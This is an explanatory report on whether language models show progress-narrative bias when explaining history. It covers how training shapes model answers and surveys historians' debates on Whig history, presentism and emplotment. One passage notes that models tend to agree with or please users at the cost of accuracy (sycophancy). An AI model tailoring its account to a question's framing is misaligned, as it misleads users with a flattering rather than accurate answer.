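# Progress-narrative bias when language models explain historical events

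## How a language model comes to write about the past

A progress narrative is an account that arranges past events as steps toward a better state, usually the present. Historians have long argued over when such accounts are fair (Herbert Butterfield called the suspect kind Whig history), and the argument now extends to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model with progress-narrative bias would systematically give progress narratives more often than the evidence and the range of historians' views warrant. No published study appears to have measured this bias as a whole, but a fair amount of research covers its parts and the kinds of training that might produce it.

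Suppose a student asks a chatbot to explain the enclosure of common land in England. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed thousands of acts that turned open fields and commons into private, fenced farms. One answer could begin with the medieval village, whose scattered strips of land made it hard for any one farmer to try something new. Enclosure gave farmers compact holdings, and they drained fields, changed their crop rotations and bred heavier animals. By 1850 English farms were feeding most of a population that had more than doubled in a century. Another answer could begin with a laborer's family that kept a cow on the common and gathered its fuel there. Large landowners petitioned Parliament, commissioners divided the land, and the family, which had no legal title, got little or nothing. This answer might end in 1830, when laborers across southern England smashed threshing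 machines.

Both answers could pass a line-by-line fact-check, but they differ in where they begin and end, what they include, and who acts (farmers who innovate, or landowners who petition). Vocabulary also matters, because the landowners called what they were doing "improvement", and a writer who repeats the word without comment partly takes their side.

Historiography is the study of how historians write history, including which sources they use, what they leave out and how they shape the result. The word also means the accumulated writing on a topic, such as the historiography of enclosure, in which scholars still dispute how much enclosure raised output and how many people it drove off the land. No account can include every fact about the past, so two writers can select different facts without either making a mistake, and their readers will come away with different ideas of what happened.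 A model's answer isn't biased just because it ends well, since an answer that tells a story of loss has a plot too. We would learn little about a model from a single answer of either kind, but more from a thousand answers if nearly all of them ended well.

People ask language models about history. In *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?*, Fuqua and Townsend report a January 2026 survey of 1,144 American adults in which 46% had used AI to learn about the history of a subject and 19% did so daily or weekly. This was the most common of the twelve tasks in the survey, slightly ahead of revising a text. "The history of a subject" also covers uncontroversial topics, such as the history of a football club, so the share who ask about contested events is presumably smaller. In *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), McClain, Anderson and colleagues found that 48% of Americans aged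 13 to 17 had used a chatbot to help research a topic for school. People also encounter AI summaries without opening a chatbot. Six in ten US adults read the ones at the top of search results, according to *Americans and AI 2026* by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026).

### Predicting text

A language model is first trained to predict text. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, scores its guess at the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right guess slightly more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to act as an assistant.

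Most of that text comes from the web. In Dolma, an openly published collection of three trillion tokens, pages from the web archive Common Crawl made up 85.3% of the total, as Barolo notes in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers. Developers usually add digitized books, academic papers, computer code and Wikipedia. According to Barolo, patterns that are overrepresented in the training text will also be overrepresented in the output. The prediction task doesn't reward balance between schools of historians. If most web pages about enclosure were revision notes that filed it under "agricultural revolution", a model would be most likely to present it that way too. Finding out whether most of them are would require counting the pages, which outsiders can't do for the leading commercial models because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the detailed composition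 of their training data private.

A base model can drift away from a question instead of just answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training methods, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, John McCain's later defeat by Obama, an executive order on faith-based organizations, plant breeders' rights and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has also had assistant training, responds to the same prompt with two sentences, which state that Bush was president and that he served two terms, from January 20, 2001 to January 20, 2009.

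Both models gave the right name. The later training changed what else the answer included and where it stopped, and the same choices shape an account of enclosure. A base model doesn't really have a usual account of enclosure, because it tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, whether that is the opening of a Victorian farming manual or of a radical pamphlet. An assistant answers in something closer to one voice, so it makes more sense to ask whether that voice is biased.

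### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Few developers publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the whole process for one family of models, with data and intermediate versions. The 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days of base training, most of it on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, and about nine days of post-training.

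The training phases overlap. Late in base training, the Olmo team mixed in instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning to prepare the model for the next phase. This makes it harder to trace a slant to its origin by asking a base model and its assistant version about the same episodes and comparing their answers. If the base model has already trained on assistant-style material, a slant that appears in both versions need not have come from the web.

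Post-training usually starts by training the model on questions paired with good replies. The model still learns by predicting the next token, and this continues until it reliably replies to a question and then stops. It learns the format of the replies as well as their content, so if the replies to history questions tend to end with a paragraph on legacy, the model will learn to do that too.

The next stage uses preference feedback, which consists of judgments by people or models about which of two or more answers is better. In the classic recipe, developers use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and outputs a single score estimating how well the judges would have liked the answer. The main model then generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the main model more likely to produce the kind that score highly.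 Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the compared answers, as the Olmo team did in its preference stage. Either way, the feedback applies to a whole answer, including how it ends, whereas example answers teach the model one token at a time.

Developers turned to preferences because many good qualities in a text can't be reduced to a formula. Lambert contrasts the question of who is president, which has a right answer, with a choice between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. An explanation of enclosure falls between the two. A judge can check the date of an act of Parliament, but whether the story should end in 1830 or 1850 is much more a matter of preference.

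Lambert also warns that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives on offer, and may not be correct. If both answers to the enclosure question end on improvement, training treats the winner as the one to imitate, including its ending. The training data also leave out most of the judges' reasons. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer had won. A rater who chose an answer for its accuracy, despite its cheerful last line, left the same record as a rater who chose it for that line. Over many comparisons, a reward model can partly separate the two preferences, provided that the data include enough answers that are accurate but not cheerful, or cheerful but not accurate.

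A newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains models on problems whose solutions a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. It takes up a growing share of computing time. No program can check an essay on enclosure in that way, and it is hard to guess how this stage affects historical writing, if at all.

Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge from prediction, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong, and points to base models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and then do better on other reasoning tests. This disagreement has limited bearing on progress-narrative bias, because both sides accept that post-training changes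 style and format, and a lean toward progress might consist of little more than different first and last paragraphs.

There is also some direct evidence that post-training can make a model's answers diverge from what it has encoded. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) studied six base models and their post-trained versions as they judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity distinguished the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether statements with and without negation were true, correcting answers that several base models had got wrong. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled newspaper texts to one model's training examples, its answers on the German texts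 improved for newspaper and textbook material but were reversed for chat messages.

Laubrock's tasks have right answers and don't involve history, so they can't show that post-training tilts historical accounts. But they do give reason not to assume that a model lacks information about the family with the cow just because an assistant's account of enclosure never mentions them. Better training text would be the remedy if the information were missing, whereas a habit of leaving it out would require changes later in the process.

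### Guidelines and the question itself

Companies also publish model specifications, documents that say how their models should behave. OpenAI published its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic has a constitution for its Claude models. These documents affect models through the other stages of training. They can help a company decide which example answers to collect and which behavior to reward. A company can also train on the document more directly. Lambert cites Amanda Askell, a lead researcher on Claude's character, as confirming that Anthropic uses its constitution in supervised training. Lambert considers it a major unknown how hard developers work to make their models follow such documents. A line in a specification about presenting several perspectives is therefore good evidence of what the company intended, but rather weak evidence of what its model writes about enclosure.

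A user's question can also assume a particular narrative. "How did enclosure modernize English farming?" assumes progress, while "How did landowners take the commons?" assumes dispossession. Language models tend to agree with or please the user at the cost of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy, so a loaded question may well produce the matching story. Anyone who tests a model for bias has to allow for this, either by using neutral wording or by asking the question both ways.

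The student who asked about enclosure would have trouble noticing any of it. According to the OER Project (2026), which publishes free history courses, historians flag conflicts in their evidence with footnotes and words like "possibly" and "might", but such words are rare in AI answers. The OER Project cites the historian Steven Lubar, who asked a model questions on subjects he knew well enough to judge the answers. Someone new to a subject can't check answers this way.

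A slant toward progress could enter at any point in this chain. The training text, the preference feedback and the written guidelines are most worth examining because they affect everyone's conversations, whereas a user's wording affects only one. But all three can have the same effect on an answer. Suppose a chatbot ends its accounts of enclosure and many other episodes by explaining how the changes laid the foundations of the modern country. That ending could have come from old textbooks, from raters who liked answers that felt finished, or from a guideline that called for a constructive tone. To find the cause, someone would have to compare versions of the model from before and after each stage, or retrain it with only one of these sources changed.

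## What historians mean by Whig history and presentism

Historians call one kind of slant in historical writing "Whig history", after Butterfield's *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). Butterfield complained that many historians praised revolutions as long as they succeeded, picked out signs of progress in the past, and ended up with "the ratification if not the glorification of the present".

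The Whigs were the English party that stood for Parliament against the crown from the late seventeenth century, and the Tories were their rivals. But Butterfield wrote "whig" with a small w, and he thought anyone could fall into the habit. He mentions Henry Hallam, a historian who bitterly opposed the Great Reform Bill, which gave more men the vote in 1832. When Hallam wrote about earlier centuries, he showed little understanding of people who had feared change just as he did.

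### How the habit works

Every historian has to leave things out. Whig historians, as Butterfield describes them, keep whatever bears on the present. One who values religious liberty, for example, searches the sixteenth century for people who seem to have wanted it, finds Martin Luther defying the pope, and draws a line from Luther through later Protestants and Whigs to modern freedom. The historian leaves out whatever doesn't fit this line, then eventually forgets having drawn it and mistakes it for a chain of causes. The reasoning is circular, because the historian used an idea of progress to choose the facts and then found progress in them.

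The same habit changes the questions historians ask. "How did religious liberty arise?" is a fair question, though Butterfield thought it would take all of history to answer it. The Whig historian turns it into "To whom must we be grateful for our religious liberty?" Someone who had spent years with sixteenth-century documents would be more likely to ask why people then were so ready to persecute others.

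Asking whom to thank also sorts people into friends and enemies of progress, and Butterfield argues that this distorts both groups. Luther seems far too modern. Like the popes, he wanted a whole society under one true religion, and Butterfield was sure that the twentieth century would have horrified him. The Catholics fare worse, because they appear only as an obstacle and nobody tries to understand what they were defending. A text can include the right caveat and still have this fault. To Butterfield, an added remark that Luther was, however, medieval in his cast of mind only proves that the rest of the narrative has been about a modernized Luther.

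Butterfield explains religious liberty as an outcome that hardly anyone set out to produce. The Reformation left two religions in the same countries, each claiming to be the only true one, and neither side could imagine a state that didn't enforce the true faith. They fought terrible wars. Some rulers then tried toleration as a stopgap until the church could reunite, and some politicians decided that persecution, though right in principle, would wreck the state. Governments gradually became umpires between religious parties, and liberty was the result. Butterfield says the Whig historian reads such a result as something people aimed for and achieved, when often their aims had failed.

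Butterfield also doubted that anyone could work out Luther's share of the credit. He thought it would be as hard as dividing the price of a suit in 1930 between the cloth's manufacturer and the people who had invented steam power and the spinning jenny. For the same reason, he denied that later events ever prove anyone right. Whig historians justified the Reformation by the liberty it eventually led to. Butterfield answered that its immediate results were disastrous for liberty, and that people had to find a new way of living together partly because the Reformation had made the old way impossible.

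Butterfield's argument goes further than it needs to. If historians could never trace something in the present to a cause four centuries earlier, they couldn't blame the past for anything either, yet they do trace the long-term effects of conquest and slavery with some success. His more modest point, that an outcome isn't evidence of what people intended, still holds.

Butterfield's claim with the most bearing on chatbots is that history grows "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged". A long monograph on the Reformation has room for accidents, reversals and people who changed their minds. A one-page summary leaves these out, so Luther and modern liberty end up a sentence apart, and liberty looks like Luther's aim. Butterfield complained that specialists had corrected the Whig story on one episode after another, but general histories just patched the corrections into the old outline.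 If he was right, an account as short as a 300-word chatbot answer would lean toward progress whoever wrote it.

Butterfield thought historians had no similar tendency toward the opposite bias. Tories and Catholics had also written partisan histories, but he believed they had to do it on purpose. He gives examples but no count, and his view isn't obviously right, since stories of a lost golden age are also short and popular.

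Butterfield does allow historians to believe in progress, as long as they know it is an assumption and don't present it as something they discovered through research. He thought research shows "how crooked and perverse the ways of progress are". Near the end of the book, he describes constitutional government and religious liberty as the joint achievement of all humanity, with Whigs and Tories, Protestants and Catholics all contributing in spite of themselves. An account can therefore report that something got better without being Whig history in his sense.

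### Macaulay's England

Butterfield named hardly any of the historians he was attacking. William Cronon, in an essay for the American Historical Association (2012), says he clearly had Thomas Babington Macaulay in mind among them. Macaulay was a Whig politician whose *History of England from the Accession of James the Second* began to appear in 1848. Its central event is the revolution of 1688, in which the Catholic king James II lost his throne to the Protestant William of Orange and Parliament gained power from the crown. Macaulay writes in the first chapter that the history of England over the previous 160 years is "eminently the history of physical, of moral, and of intellectual improvement".

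Macaulay's third chapter compares the England of 1685 with that of his own day. In discussing enclosure, he estimates that a fourth part of England had been "turned from a wild into a garden". He describes a peasant who once kept geese on the common, snared wildfowl on the fen and cut turf there for the winter, and he admits that better farming took these things away. But he gives the peasant only a few sentences, then lists many advantages that he treats as having already made up for the loss, including a quicker journey to market, lighted streets and better surgery.

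Much of that chapter is still a reasonable argument. Macaulay says what he is comparing and gives figures for wages and other conditions, so a reader could check whether he is right. He also thought he was correcting a popular error, the belief that Stuart England had been more pleasant than the England of his own day. Butterfield thought the opposite error came naturally.

Macaulay's account of causes is harder to defend. In 1689 the new rulers accepted a Declaration of Right, which listed things a king could not do without Parliament. Macaulay insists that it created no new rights but writes that it contained the germ of every good law passed since, including the acts that ended the slave trade and relieved Catholics of their civil disabilities. The word "germ" lets him connect 1689 to those acts without saying what happened in between. Parliament opened the African trade to all English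 merchants in 1698, and their ships carried more than two million captives across the Atlantic before Parliament banned the traffic in 1807. The settlement of 1689 also barred Catholics from the throne.

Macaulay has similar trouble with toleration. James II, the villain of the book, suspended the penal laws against both Catholics and Protestant dissenters in 1687. The victors' Toleration Act of 1689 was narrower, excluding Catholics and anyone who denied the Trinity. This is awkward for a historian who ranks people by their service to religious liberty, and Macaulay deals with it by treating James's declaration as an illegal trick to win over the dissenters. He may have been right about James's motives, which historians still dispute, but he was much readier to look for bad motives on the losing side.

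Macaulay wrote the end of his second volume in 1848, a year of revolutions across Europe, and he argues there that England had escaped one because of what its people did in 1688. For law, property and peaceful streets, he says, "our gratitude is due", under God, to the Long Parliament, the Convention that offered William the crown, and William himself. He is answering, almost word for word, the question that Butterfield warned against.

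### Can a short history avoid it?

Critics have complained ever since that Butterfield's target is vague. The historian E. H. Carr joked that the only Whig the book named was Charles James Fox, a politician and not a historian, and the only historian it named was Lord Acton, who was not a Whig. Stefan Collini reread the book decades later and found it stylish but oddly elusive, as he wrote in *Herbert Butterfield* in the London Review of Books.

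Cronon's essay "Two Cheers for the Whig Interpretation of History", written when he was president of the American Historical Association, takes the problem of abridgment most seriously. He accepts that abridgment pushes writers toward progress narratives, but he argues that history cannot be written without it and that members of the public reasonably want to know how their own world came about. A history also usually ends somewhere different from where it began, or there would be little to tell. If every account in which something new and welcome emerges counts as Whig history, nobody who writes for the public can avoid the label.

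Cronon gives only two cheers because he thinks writers can still avoid the worst of Whig history. They can avoid dividing people into heroes and villains, include enough of the turns in events that the ending doesn't look inevitable, and try not to judge people by standards that would seem unfair if someone in the future applied them to us. All of this is possible in a few paragraphs, although some of it takes words that a short account can't easily spare. Cronon is therefore defending only the shape of the story, not the sorting of people by their usefulness to the present.

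Butterfield also partly changed his mind. In his wartime book *The Englishman and His History* (1944), he declared that the English were all "exultant and unrepentant whigs". He still thought that the Whig version contained bad history, but he now argued that it had greatly benefited English politics by teaching people to see liberty as an inheritance and to prefer gradual reform to starting again. He also thought that if people discarded the Whig story, another would probably soon replace it. Five years later he published *The Origins of Modern Science, 1300–1800*, and Cronon points out that the title itself implies a line from beginnings to modernity.

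The wartime defense is about usefulness, so it doesn't rebut the charge of inaccuracy. A false account of the past may well make people better citizens. But the defense does explain why progress narratives persist after they are corrected, and why governments and schools might want them even when historians don't.

### Present-day ideas in past minds

Presentism, which means reading or judging the past through the ideas, standards or concerns of the present, is a wider and vaguer charge than Whig history. Armitage (2022), in *In Defense of Presentism*, counts at least five meanings among historians, including Whig history, and quotes a colleague who calls the word "slippery, amorphous, and polyvalent". The French historian François Hartog uses it in another of the five senses, to describe a condition of modern society rather than a fault in historical writing. In this condition, the past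 matters less and less, the future has become hard to imagine, and the present seems to be everywhere.

Readers sometimes find a modern idea in a text written before the idea existed. *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, a 1969 essay by the intellectual historian Quentin Skinner, describes several ways in which scholars do this. Some had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer, with a view on the separation of powers, but that doctrine took shape long after his death, so he could not have meant to contribute to a debate about it. In a related mistake, which Skinner called the "mythology of prolepsis", a historian confuses an action's later importance with what the person was doing at the time. His example is the claim that Petrarch opened the Renaissance by climbing Mont Ventoux. The climb may seem significant in that way in hindsight, but Petrarch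 can't have climbed the mountain in order to open the Renaissance.

David Hackett Fischer's *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) describes a fault he calls *nunc pro tunc*, Latin for "now for then", in which a historian defines an earlier stage of a story by a later one. Fischer compares this to pruning away the dead branches of the past and keeping only the twigs that grew into the modern forest. The mistake Skinner describes can occur in a single sentence about one person's intentions, whereas the one Fischer describes affects a whole narrative. A historian of enclosure would make the first mistake by writing that landowners in 1770 were laying the foundations of the industrial economy, as though they had known there would be one. The historian would make the second by treating the open-field village throughout as "pre-industrial" and mentioning only the customs that industry would replace.

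Both rules are easy to push too far. If historians could use only the words and knowledge of the people they study, they could explain very little. *In Defense of Presentism*, by the philosopher of science Hull (1979; Armitage later used the same title), distinguishes finding out about the past from telling readers about it. Both depend on the present. A historian may use modern astronomy to date a document that mentions an eclipse without implying that its writer understood eclipses as we do.

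Hull's examples come mostly from Charles Darwin. Darwin explained inheritance by tiny particles called gemmules, and Hull agrees that it is a mistake to treat these as genes or to criticize Darwin for not having the modern idea. But modern readers will think of genes whether or not the historian mentions them. When they find Darwin commenting on three-to-one ratios in inheritance, they will probably think he had discovered what Mendel did. To prevent this, the historian has to know modern genetics and discuss it.

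Historians also use modern knowledge to identify what needs explaining. If Darwin had written that snow is black, we would not simply record this as one of his beliefs. We would ask whether he really believed it, and why, because we know that snow was white in his day. Hull's argument supports using present-day words and facts as tools, so long as the writer keeps them apart from what people thought at the time. It does not justify saying that Darwin was working toward the gene.

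The historian of science Naomi Oreskes (2013) argues in *Why I Am a Presentist* that there are several kinds of presentism and that at least one of them is unavoidable. Her defense starts from the continuity between past and present, which is easier to assume for some subjects than for others. Rocks and human bodies behave much as they did in 1500, so a historian of bubonic plague can use modern genetic evidence, and Armitage sees no reason to refuse it. He is more doubtful about using recent human events this way, such as treating the Arab Spring of 2011 as a guide to the French Revolution. Beliefs and customs change a great deal, so the comparison may suggest good questions but still lead historians to the wrong answers.

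Presentism is also easier to defend in the history of science than in other kinds of history. Modern genetics is better than Darwin's, and few historians would dispute that scientists improved on him. By contrast, whether English farming improved between 1750 and 1850 depends on whether we ask about yields, wages or access to common land. Hull suspected that his argument held for history in general, but he limited his paper to science.

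### Judging the dead

Historians have a separate dispute about moral verdicts. Butterfield thought Whig historians were drawn to them, because a writer who speaks for posterity can easily start to feel like a judge. He added that the Whig method doesn't necessarily lead to such verdicts. A writer can tell a smooth story of progress without blaming anyone, or condemn a cruelty without making it part of such a story.

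Butterfield wanted historians to stop judging altogether. He said they were trained as detectives, and their job was to explain how Mary Tudor came to persecute Protestants and why Catherine de' Medici sought toleration. The ethics of persecution may be clear in general, but it is much harder to decide how far to blame Mary when her age considered persecution a duty, and harder still to praise Catherine for toleration if she was merely worldly and indifferent. He feared that historians who condemned people would stop trying to understand them.

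Butterfield was arguing against Lord Acton, the Victorian historian who wrote that power tends to corrupt. Acton held that history should uphold a moral standard, and he warned against explaining people's actions so fully that one ends up excusing them. Butterfield admits that this was a serious worry. Some historians write as if calling a fifteenth-century pope a product of his age settled whether he was guilty, which it does not. Butterfield took this as a reason to leave the question of guilt alone, while Acton took it as a reason to lean toward severity.

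Lynn Hunt, a historian of the French Revolution, argued in "Against Presentism", a 2002 column she wrote as president of the American Historical Association, that presentism at its worst encourages moral complacency. The Greeks had slavery, David Hume was a racist, European women supported empire, and we come out of each comparison looking better. Hunt objects to the feeling of superiority that comes with such findings, but she doesn't say the findings are wrong or irrelevant, and she rejects thoroughgoing relativism. In her classes, students first looked down on Hegel for his racist remarks about Africa, then realized that later generations would have the same advantage over them.

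Hunt's complaint shows that a harsh account of the past can also be a progress narrative. An answer that condemns slavery at length and ends by observing that people now know better is flattering to the present, just as one that plays slavery down is. Counting critical words in a text would not detect this kind of bias.

Few historians follow Butterfield fully. Many readers would find an account of a massacre evasive if it didn't call the massacre wrong, and Armitage notes that reconstructing the reasoning of people who committed genocide doesn't mean approving of it. Historians are also inconsistent. Hull observes in a footnote that historians who would never blame Darwin for his mistakes about heredity feel free to condemn him as a racist, although his views on race were as "enlightened" by nineteenth-century standards as his views on heredity. Writers can include moral condemnation without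 relying on present-day values by reporting the objections people raised at the time. For example, commoners petitioned against enclosure, and enslaved people resisted slavery.

### Writing for the present

A history writer's choice of topic always has something to do with the present. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce put this strongly when he said that all history is contemporary history. Oreskes calls choosing topics this way "motivational presentism" and considers it both unavoidable and good. She has written about the tobacco industry's misuse of science because of what such campaigns do now. Chang (2020), in *Presentist History for Pluralist Science*, compares writing history to holding funerals, which are for the living.

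In her column for the American Historical Association, Hunt worried that students were flocking to the twentieth century and that history might be reduced to a search for the roots of present identities. She wanted readers to meet people who were hardly like them. But she also credited women's history and African American history with fundamental contributions, and she wrote that new concerns invariably reveal parts of the past that earlier historians had overlooked.

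Twenty years later, in August 2022, another president of the association restarted the argument. James Sweet, a historian of Africa and the African diaspora, published a column called "Is History History?", which built on Hunt's. He argued that historians were increasingly reading the past through current debates over race, gender and capitalism, and so kept finding present concerns in it. His examples included the *New York Times*'s 1619 Project, which placed slavery at the center of the American story, and the use of history in recent Supreme Court opinions on guns and abortion. Sweet's column met a much harsher response than Hunt's. Many historians took it as an attack on scholars of race and gender, and he apologized within days. As summarized in Bunk's *Lynn A. Hunt*, a page of links to writing about history, one reply said that blaming younger scholars' mindset would solve none of the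 profession's problems, and two other historians answered that history and politics had always been interwoven.

Sweet's column conflated two complaints that need different evidence. Counting topics could show that historians choose too many from the news, but showing that they misread the past would require finding misreadings in particular works. A historian who studies slavery because of present-day racism may well describe the eighteenth century accurately, and may notice sources that others overlooked.

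Armitage defends presentism, roughly on the grounds that historians who reject it wholesale give up too much, including causal explanation and any duty to the living. He accepts Oreskes's motivational presentism and also favors a "critical" kind, proposed by the historian of biology Laurent Loison, which uses the accidents of the past to show that the present was never the goal. He argues more forcefully for the duty to the living in a later statement, which supplied the title of the Boston 1775 blog post *More than ever, historians must write to the present* (2023).

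Armitage doesn't defend Whig history. He writes that few historians would want to be accused of the teleology (explaining events by an end toward which they are supposed to lead) that he finds in Francis Fukuyama's *The End of History and the Last Man* and Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now*. Pinker is a debatable example, because he relies heavily on statistics of health, wealth and violence, which can show that life improved without showing that history was heading there. On the main points, though, Hunt and Armitage agree more than their titles suggest. Both accept that historians take questions from the present, but object when they take their answers from it too. Hunt worries more about self-satisfaction, and Armitage about irrelevance.

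### Faults that can be checked separately

A text can have any one of the following faults without the others. This report classifies them using points on which critics of Whig history and presentism, such as Butterfield and Hunt, agree with defenders such as Cronon and Armitage, because nobody in these disputes offers a survey of the profession.

Most historians would condemn an account for:

- choosing its facts by their outcome, so that the laborer's family vanishes from the story of enclosure because nothing modern descends from it;
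- dividing people into friends and enemies of progress;
- presenting a result as a purpose, or as bound to happen;
- giving people ideas or aims that they could not have had;
- treating a later benefit as proof that an earlier action was right.

Historians disagree about moral judgment by present standards. Butterfield wanted to exclude it, Acton demanded it, and many historians now accept it if the writer has first tried to understand the people being judged.

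Many accept, with some care:

- choosing a topic because it matters today;
- using modern terms and knowledge to explain the past, if the reader can tell that they are modern;
- tracing how something in the present came about;
- calling a change an improvement, if the writer says by what measure and for whom.

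## When a story of progress counts as bias, and how to measure it

A writer who avoids every fault on that list must still decide what kind of story to tell about enclosure. The American historian Hayden White used the word emplotment for shaping a set of events into a particular kind of story. In *Metahistory* (1973) he drew on the literary critic Northrop Frye to describe four kinds: romance, comedy, tragedy and satire.

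In a romance, heroes overcome a world that resists them. In a comedy, people or forces in conflict reach a settlement, at least for a while, and their society is healthier for it. A tragedy ends in defeat, but the audience learns about the limits people live within. A satire presents all these hopes as naive. White's nineteenth-century masters of these forms were Jules Michelet for romance, Leopold von Ranke for comedy, Alexis de Tocqueville for tragedy and Jacob Burckhardt for satire. Progress narratives are mostly romances or comedies, and a comedy can include much suffering if the suffering leads to a settlement.

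White also made the stronger claim that the best grounds for preferring one perspective on history to another are "ultimately aesthetic or moral" and don't come from the evidence. If he was right, we could dislike a model's progress narratives on those grounds, but we couldn't call them biased.

The philosopher of education Jon Levisohn answers this with one of White's own remarks in *Stories about Stories about History* (2002). White conceded that nobody would accept the life of President Kennedy as a comedy. Levisohn points out that here a fact, the assassination, rules out a plot. It does so only in combination with other beliefs, such as that a violent early death is a misfortune, but nearly everyone shares those. Levisohn doesn't think the facts rule out every plot but one, and often several still fit. We can therefore call a model biased if it uses plots that the evidence rules out,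 or if it keeps picking one of the remaining plots far more often than people who know the subject do.

### The Dust Bowl told twice

The best-known illustration is William Cronon's 1992 article "A Place for Stories," which compares two histories, both published in 1979, of the Dust Bowl, the part of the southern Great Plains where drought and wind stripped the soil from farms in the 1930s. In Paul Bonnifield's *The Dust Bowl*, a natural disaster hits a community of settlers, who hold on through toughness and ingenuity, often in spite of federal officials. They stay, rebuild and help feed the country. In Donald Worster's *Dust Bowl*, farmers chasing profit have plowed up the grass that held the soil in place, and the storms are the natural result of a culture that treats land as capital.

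Cronon observes that the two historians worked from much the same facts and characters. They have few factual disagreements. But in Bonnifield's book the settlers struggle against nature, and the great plowing of the 1910s and 1920s is part of a hopeful story of settlement. In Worster's book the settlers harm nature, and the plowing starts the catastrophe. Cronon calls plots like Bonnifield's progressive, because things are better at the end than at the beginning, and plots like Worster's tragic or declensionist, because things are worse.

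The starting date strongly affects whether a history reads as progress. A history of the plains that opens with empty, difficult land can only show improvement, but one that opens with the Native peoples who hunted bison there will look very different. Cronon quotes the Crow chief Plenty Coups, who said "After this nothing happened" when his life story reached the disappearance of the buffalo.

Cronon rejected the idea that any story is as good as any other. He asked that a history contradict no known facts and make ecological sense, and that its writer answer to a community of critics. These conditions would exclude an account of the Dust Bowl in which the plowing had nothing to do with the dust, but they would allow both Bonnifield's story and Worster's. A model that told the same one of these two stories every time would be slanted on this subject, whichever one it told.

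### What a plot can leave out

Emplotment can also lead historians to omit or diminish an event. Between 1791 and 1804, enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up, defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti. The anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argues in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that Western historians diminished this revolution in two ways. With "formulas of erasure", they left it out or called it only a "revolt". Eric Hobsbawm, whom Trouillot admired, scarcely mentions Haiti in his book on the age of revolution. With "formulas of banalization", they kept the details but removed their significance, for example by crediting the French defeat to yellow fever more than to the former slaves. Trouillot found more erasure in textbooks and popular histories, and more banalization among specialists.

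He traced both habits to how Europeans had reacted at the time. In October 1791 Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a French opponent of the slave trade, told the assembly in Paris that news of the rising had to be false, since fifty thousand slaves could not have gathered so fast and acted together. When the news proved true, commentators credited the rising to royalists, the British or other outsiders.

A banalizing account can consist entirely of true statements. One of Trouillot's examples is the remark that some American slaves were better fed than British workers. Such silences don't always favor a story of progress. Trouillot considers Haiti's revolution the most radical political revolution of its age, so historians who left it out also left out a great advance in freedom. But the omission also protected a progress narrative about France and the United States, which had proclaimed universal rights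 but failed to honor them when slaves acted on them. A count of omissions would include these silences but wouldn't show whether they favored a story of progress.

Seamster and Ray (2018), in *Against Teleology in the Study of Race*, accuse sociologists of assuming progress before they look for it. Ray and Randolph, in *Critical Race Theory, Afro-Pessimism, and Racial Progress Narratives*, describe the progress usually assumed as slow but inevitable. Seamster and Ray object to a "ritualistic caveat that 'things are getting better'" in work on race, which they think amounts to asking people to be patient when they have no reason to be.

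Their most useful argument, which follows the sociologist Andrew Abbott, is that researchers pick arbitrary start and end dates and then treat them as the real beginning and end of a process. American civil rights seem to improve steadily if the story runs from 1940 to 1970. In a story that starts in 1870, white Southerners spend decades taking away rights that constitutional amendments had guaranteed after the Civil War, and the laws of the 1950s and 1960s mostly restore them.

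Other sociologists make the reverse complaint. *Beyond Conflict*, an article in *Theory and Society*, counts rising living standards and declines in racial and gender inequality among the discipline's blind spots, and blames theory and ideology for them. The two sides may partly be describing different things, since a legal right can expand while a gap in wealth grows. Still, an assumption that racial hierarchy is permanent needs as much support as an assumption of progress, and Seamster and Ray treat race as hierarchical by definition, which makes it hard to see what evidence could convince them that the hierarchy had weakened.

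### When things did get better

Some progress narratives are correct. By common estimates, more than 40% of children worldwide died before their fifth birthday in 1800. United Nations estimates put the share at about 9% in 1990 and below 4% in 2022. The trend is still downward if the starting date is 1850 or 1950, and it holds in every large region, although AIDS raised the rate for some years in parts of southern Africa. Calling this an improvement does not impose present-day values on the past, because letters and gravestones show that parents in 1800 wanted their children to live.

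Balancing this decline against an invented drawback to seem fair would make an answer worse. An answer could be right about the direction of the change and still be wrong about how it happened. A writer might give doctors the credit that belongs to sewers and vaccination campaigns, or present the fall as bound to happen, which is one of the faults Butterfield complained of.

Violence is a much harder case. Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that it has declined over long stretches of history and that people today may be living in the most peaceful era yet. His evidence on murder is strong. In western Europe the homicide rate fell from tens of killings per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to around one in the twentieth century. Historians dispute some of the medieval figures, but few doubt that the drop was large.

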